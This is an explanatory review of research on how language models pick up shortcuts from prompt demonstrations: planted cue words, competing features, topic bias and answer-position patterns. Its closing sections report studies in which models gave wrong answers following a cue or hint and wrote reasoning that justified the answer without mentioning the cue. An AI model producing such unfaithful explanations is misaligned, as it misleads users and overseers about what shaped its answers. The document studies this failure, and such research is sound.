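In the 2024 evaluation mentioned earlier, GPT-4 did very well on word overlap without fine-tuning or demonstrations, but not on negation. *DecodingTrust*, a 2023 evaluation, found that some HANS-type cues in the demonstrations could mislead GPT-4, though less easily than they misled GPT-3.5.

Fine-tuned models can still fail badly on HANS, as the baselines in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* did in 2025. But comparing them with GPT-4 would have the same flaw as the 2022 comparisons, because the models differ in more than whether they were prompted or fine-tuned.

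The 2025 study that gave the same models new information through prompts or fine-tuning avoided that flaw, but it did not test for shortcuts. The best challenge-set evidence comparing prompting and fine-tuning on models of equal size still comes from OPT and Pythia, which are much weaker than the models of 2026. The test would be hard for outsiders to repeat on the leading commercial models. Mosbach and colleagues left out GPT-3 because OpenAI did not make clear which method its fine-tuning service used.

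## Did models pick up new shortcuts from the examples in the prompt?

Some models picked up new shortcuts from the examples in the prompt, and how strongly depended on the cue and the task. A few demonstrations can contain accidental patterns, such as an irrelevant word that appears in every positive review, though they are too few to reproduce the artifacts that fine-tuned models learn from datasets. A cue like this affects only the test items that contain it, whereas majority label and recency bias can push every answer toward the same label.

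Researchers in 2021 and 2022 raised the possibility that models picked up new shortcuts from the examples in the prompt, but did not test it directly. Researchers began planting superficial cues in the examples in 2023, and a survey, *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, followed in late 2024.

### Planting a cue

Here is a hypothetical prompt with a planted word:

| Part of the prompt | Review | Label |
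|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | I saw it on Friday and loved it. | Positive |
| Demonstration | Dull from start to finish. | Negative |
| Demonstration | A perfect film for a Friday. | Positive |
| Demonstration | The plot made no sense. | Negative |
| New case | We left early on Friday, bored. | ? |

Two rules fit all four demonstrations: favourable reviews are labelled positive, and reviews that mention Friday are labelled positive. The rules give different labels for the new case, so the model's answer shows which rule had more influence.

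A wrong answer could have other causes, since the extra word might make the prompt or the review harder to read. Researchers therefore need four measurements. Suppose a model gets these scores on unfavourable reviews:

| Demonstrations | Reviews without "Friday" | Reviews with "Friday" |
|---|---|---|
| No "Friday" | 90% | 88% |
| "Friday" in the positive ones | 89% | 60% |

Adding the word to the reviews alone lowers the score by two points, and adding it to the demonstrations alone lowers it by one. Adding it to both lowers the score by 30, so about 27 points of that drop come from the link the prompt created between the word and the label.

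Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, ran this test on two sizes of GPT-2 and four sizes of OPT, with four demonstrations per prompt. They added a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." to the end of every demonstration with one label, then added the same text to the end of test items with the other label.

Planting the cue word lowered the larger GPT-2's accuracy on SST-2 film reviews from 63.3% to 12.2%. Guessing would have scored far higher, so the model was following the word. Planting a cue only in the demonstrations changed accuracy by less than five points in every case except one, where accuracy rose by 6.4 points. Planting it only in the test items changed accuracy by less than four points.

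The first of these controls also shows that the models still used sentiment, even though the cue could outweigh it. A model that used only the cue would have given every review without it the same label and scored about 50%. The OPT models stayed close to their usual accuracy on those reviews.

### Were larger models more easily misled?

Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models rely more on shortcuts in the prompt. The table averages their OPT results over four datasets: two of film reviews, one of product reviews and one of offensive posts.

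| OPT parameters | Accuracy without the cue | Points lost, planted word | Points lost, planted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 84.1% | 8.8 | 29.6 |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7% | 5.4 | 30.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 86.8% | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| 13 billion | 90.0% | 18.9 | 32.9 |

With the word, the largest model lost about twice as much as the others, but losses among the three smaller models showed no steady trend with size. With the planted sentence, size made little difference, though on product reviews the largest model lost the least, 35 points compared with 49 to 59 for the others.

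The loss also overstates the largest model's weakness because that model started from a higher score. With the planted sentence, it still averaged 57%, slightly above the smallest OPT model's 55%. The comparison between the two GPT-2 models is even weaker evidence, since the smaller one scored close to chance without a planted cue.

The paper reports the same effect of model size in information extraction, where models had to pick out a film director's name or a departure date from a sentence, but the OPT results don't support this. When the researchers added a word around the directors' names in the demonstrations and around an actor's name in the test item, the smallest OPT model lost 15.6 points and the largest lost 6.6.

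### Other kinds of cue

A cue did the most harm at the end of the text, less at the beginning, and the least at a random position. Writing style also worked as a cue, and accuracy fell noticeably when Tang and colleagues used biblical or Shakespearean English to mark a label. Style is probably a more realistic risk than a stray sentence, since someone could easily take all the negative examples in a prompt from one writer.

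Choosing prompts that did well on ordinary items did not remove the effect. The main results already came from the ten prompts with the best validation scores for each dataset, and the effect also persisted with the good prompts in a separate comparison of good, medium and bad prompts.

In prompts with eight demonstrations, planting the sentence in one of them hurt accuracy more than planting it in four. This is hard to explain as learning a rule, because four consistent examples should be stronger evidence for a rule than one. Tang and colleagues see the result as evidence of the models' remarkable ability to spot shortcuts.

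The models may instead have copied the label of the demonstration that most resembled the test item. If the test item shared its closing sentence with only one demonstration, that demonstration would stand out. In 2026, Gao and Gao found a circuit in small open models that looks up labels in roughly this way, but nobody has shown that it explains the OPT results.

### Which of two rules did models prefer?

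In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) used features that occur naturally in text. In each prompt, two features predicted the labels of all 16 demonstrations equally well. For example, every review labelled "1" might be favourable and end with an exclamation mark, while every review labelled "0" might be unfavourable and end with a full stop. The labels "1" and "0" did not indicate which feature mattered.

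The researchers then tested the models on 1,200 items where the two features pointed to different labels. They shuffled the demonstrations and used contextual calibration to reduce the influence of order and label bias. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the dataset's usual task. The rest followed the competing feature, so 50% means no preference.

| Usual task | Competing feature | GPT-3 (davinci) | text-davinci-002 |
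|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Final punctuation | 98.3 | 99.1 |
| Sentiment | Contains "food" or "nice" | 95.5 | 97.8 |
| Sentiment | Source of the review (IMDb or Yelp) | 56.1 | 92.4 |
| NLI | Word overlap | 30.5 | 60.8 |
| NLI | Genre of the text | 11.5 | 65.9 |
| Yes/no questions | Word overlap | 41.1 | 71.3 |
| Detecting toxic comments | Words in capitals | 32.4 | 48.8 |

Both models followed sentiment much more often than punctuation or single words. The planted-word results conflict with this less than they seem to, because the largest OPT model still got about 75% of SST-2 reviews right when the planted word conflicted with the sentiment. GPT-3 followed the competing word less than 5% of the time, which counts against the idea that larger models generally rely more on shortcuts. But the two studies used different model families, cues and numbers of demonstrations, so comparing them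 can't isolate the effect of size.

On NLI, the original GPT-3 followed word overlap, the cue that HANS targets, about 70% of the time. Sixteen demonstrations that happened to agree with this cue were enough for the model to use it. GPT-3 may have been unable to judge entailment rather than preferring overlap, since a model that can do only one of two tasks will follow that one. By contrast, text-davinci-002, which was instruction-tuned, leaned towards the usual task on NLI and yes/no questions.

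### Is it wrong to follow a perfect cue?

If every favourable review in a prompt ends with an exclamation mark and the labels are just "1" and "0", the examples don't establish whether the task is to judge sentiment or punctuation, so sorting the test reviews by punctuation would not be a mistake. Si, Friedman and colleagues point out that a user could have intended either feature, and they treat the results as model preferences that help or hurt depending on what the user wanted.

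The objection is weaker against Tang and colleagues because their label words, such as "Positive" and "Negative", indicate the task. Four demonstrations are also poor evidence for a rule about a particular word. Suppose 200 irrelevant words each have a 10% chance of appearing in any review. The chance that a given word appears in both positive reviews and neither negative one is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.8%. On average, between one and two of the 200 words would match the labels perfectly by accident.

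The planted sentence "This is a shortcut." is so odd at the end of a film review that a person might reasonably wonder whether it was a signal. Tang and colleagues state that human participants ignore planted cues, but they give no data on this.

A stronger design includes demonstrations that rule the cue out. Si, Friedman and colleagues changed half of the demonstrations so that the two features disagreed and the label followed the intended one. When the intended task was NLI and the competing cue was overlap, the share of answers that followed entailment rose from 30.5% to 54.9% for GPT-3 and from 60.8% to 73.1% for text-davinci-002. GPT-3 still gave the answer that matched the overlap cue on 45% of the items. Since guessing would produce that answer about 50% of the time, GPT-3 may again have been unable to do the task rather than relying on the cue.

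The reverse test is easier to interpret because a person can easily sort reviews by punctuation. In half of the demonstrations, punctuation and sentiment disagreed, and the label followed punctuation. Text-davinci-002 still followed sentiment for 98% of the reviews. Stating the punctuation rule in an instruction reduced this to about 85%, and an explanation after each demonstration reduced it to about 50%. What the model learned in training could therefore override both the examples and a plain statement of the task.

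### When the familiar meaning is the shortcut

*Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2024) uses "shortcut" for this second kind of failure. The model relies on what it already associates with the words in the demonstrations and neglects how the prompt pairs inputs with labels.

The main example is a news article about a video game, which GPT-J should have labelled "technology". The model answered "business" when the demonstrations were mostly about business and "sports" when they leaned towards sport. Both prompts had the same labels in the same order, so majority label bias and recency bias cannot explain the difference. Over 100 test articles, 25 from each category, the average probability of "business" was 0.34 with the business-themed prompt and 0.28 with the sport-themed one.

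Their correction, in-context calibration, estimates this preference from the demonstrations themselves. It removes each demonstration in turn, has the model predict its label from the others, and repeats the prediction with that demonstration's words shuffled. The average of these predictions replaces the "N/A" probabilities in contextual calibration.

Over 27 datasets, this raised GPT-J's average macro-F1 from 48 to 60 with ordinary labels, and from 40 to 49 when numbers replaced them. Like contextual calibration, the method can only remove a constant preference for some labels. The gains show that this preference had been masking some of GPT-J's ability. This is a more modest claim than that of Jang and colleagues, who say the method helps models learn new pairings of inputs and labels.

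### Patterns in multiple-choice answers

The position of the right answer can also be a cue. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice demonstrations in which the correct option was always "(A)". According to Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, this led the models to write reasoning that justified "(A)" on a new question. The reasoning did not mention the pattern, so readers would not learn from it what had influenced the answer.

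Chua and colleagues tested related cues on GPT-3.5 Turbo. In one test, a black square marked the correct option in every demonstration and a wrong option in the final question. The model chose that wrong option 52 percentage points more often than without the squares. The researchers read 1,040 answers that agreed with one of their cues. None of the answers from the black-square test mentioned the squares.

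A square beside every correct answer looks like an answer key, so the model may have correctly inferred that the user wanted the marked option. Even then, an accurate explanation would have included that inference instead of the reasons the model invented.

The objection applies less to another of their tests, because the question itself defines the task. The model had to judge whether a bet was worth taking, based on its expected value. A bet with a 90% chance of winning $100 and a 10% chance of losing $50 has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = $85, so it was worth taking even if the person lost. In the demonstrations, the person had won every bet worth taking and lost all the others. When the final question broke this pattern, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the wrong answer 34 percentage points more often than with demonstrations in which outcome and label disagreed.

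The researchers also included the test question itself in the prompt as a demonstration with a wrong answer, and added a warning that this answer might not be correct. The model gave that wrong answer 36 percentage points more often than it did without the demonstration.

Further training reduced some of these effects. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned the model to reason the same way whether or not a user suggested an answer. This lowered the effect of the squares from 52 to 21 points, although similar fine-tuning without the suggestions also lowered it to 34. The effect of the betting pattern fell only from 34 to 25 points.

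### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Models trained to reason at length before answering produce responses that mention such cues more often, though many still omit them. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, repeated the black-square test and counted only cases where the cue changed a model's answer. DeepSeek R1's responses cited the squares as an influence in 25% of these cases, compared with 35% for a Gemini 2.0 reasoning model and 17% for a Qwen one. The highest rate among models without such training was 3%, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

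Some of the reasoning supports the charitable interpretation, that the model was guessing what the task was. In one answer, the Gemini model wrote that its calculation favoured another option but concluded that the user wanted it to follow the examples and choose the marked one.

These tests may also overstate how strongly the omission of a cue suggests that a model's reasoning is misleading. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint.

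Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, found that answer position had almost no effect on three commercial models (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model three demonstrations whose correct answer was always B, followed by one of 100 medical exam questions. When the right answer was not B, the models chose B only 1–2% of the time. Their accuracy was 1 to 10 points higher than when the demonstrations' answers were in random positions, the opposite of the expected effect.

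The researchers suggest that newer models may be more robust, or that the questions may have been too easy. The models got 86–92% of the same questions right without demonstrations, so they rarely needed a hint. Three answers are also a short pattern. With five options, three correct answers would share the same letter by chance in about one prompt in 25. A longer run of demonstrations and harder questions would make a tougher test.

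The same models were easily misled by explicit cues. When the prompt ended with a hint that a wrong option was correct, they chose that option 74–85% of the time. Claude acknowledged the hint in about half of the cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.
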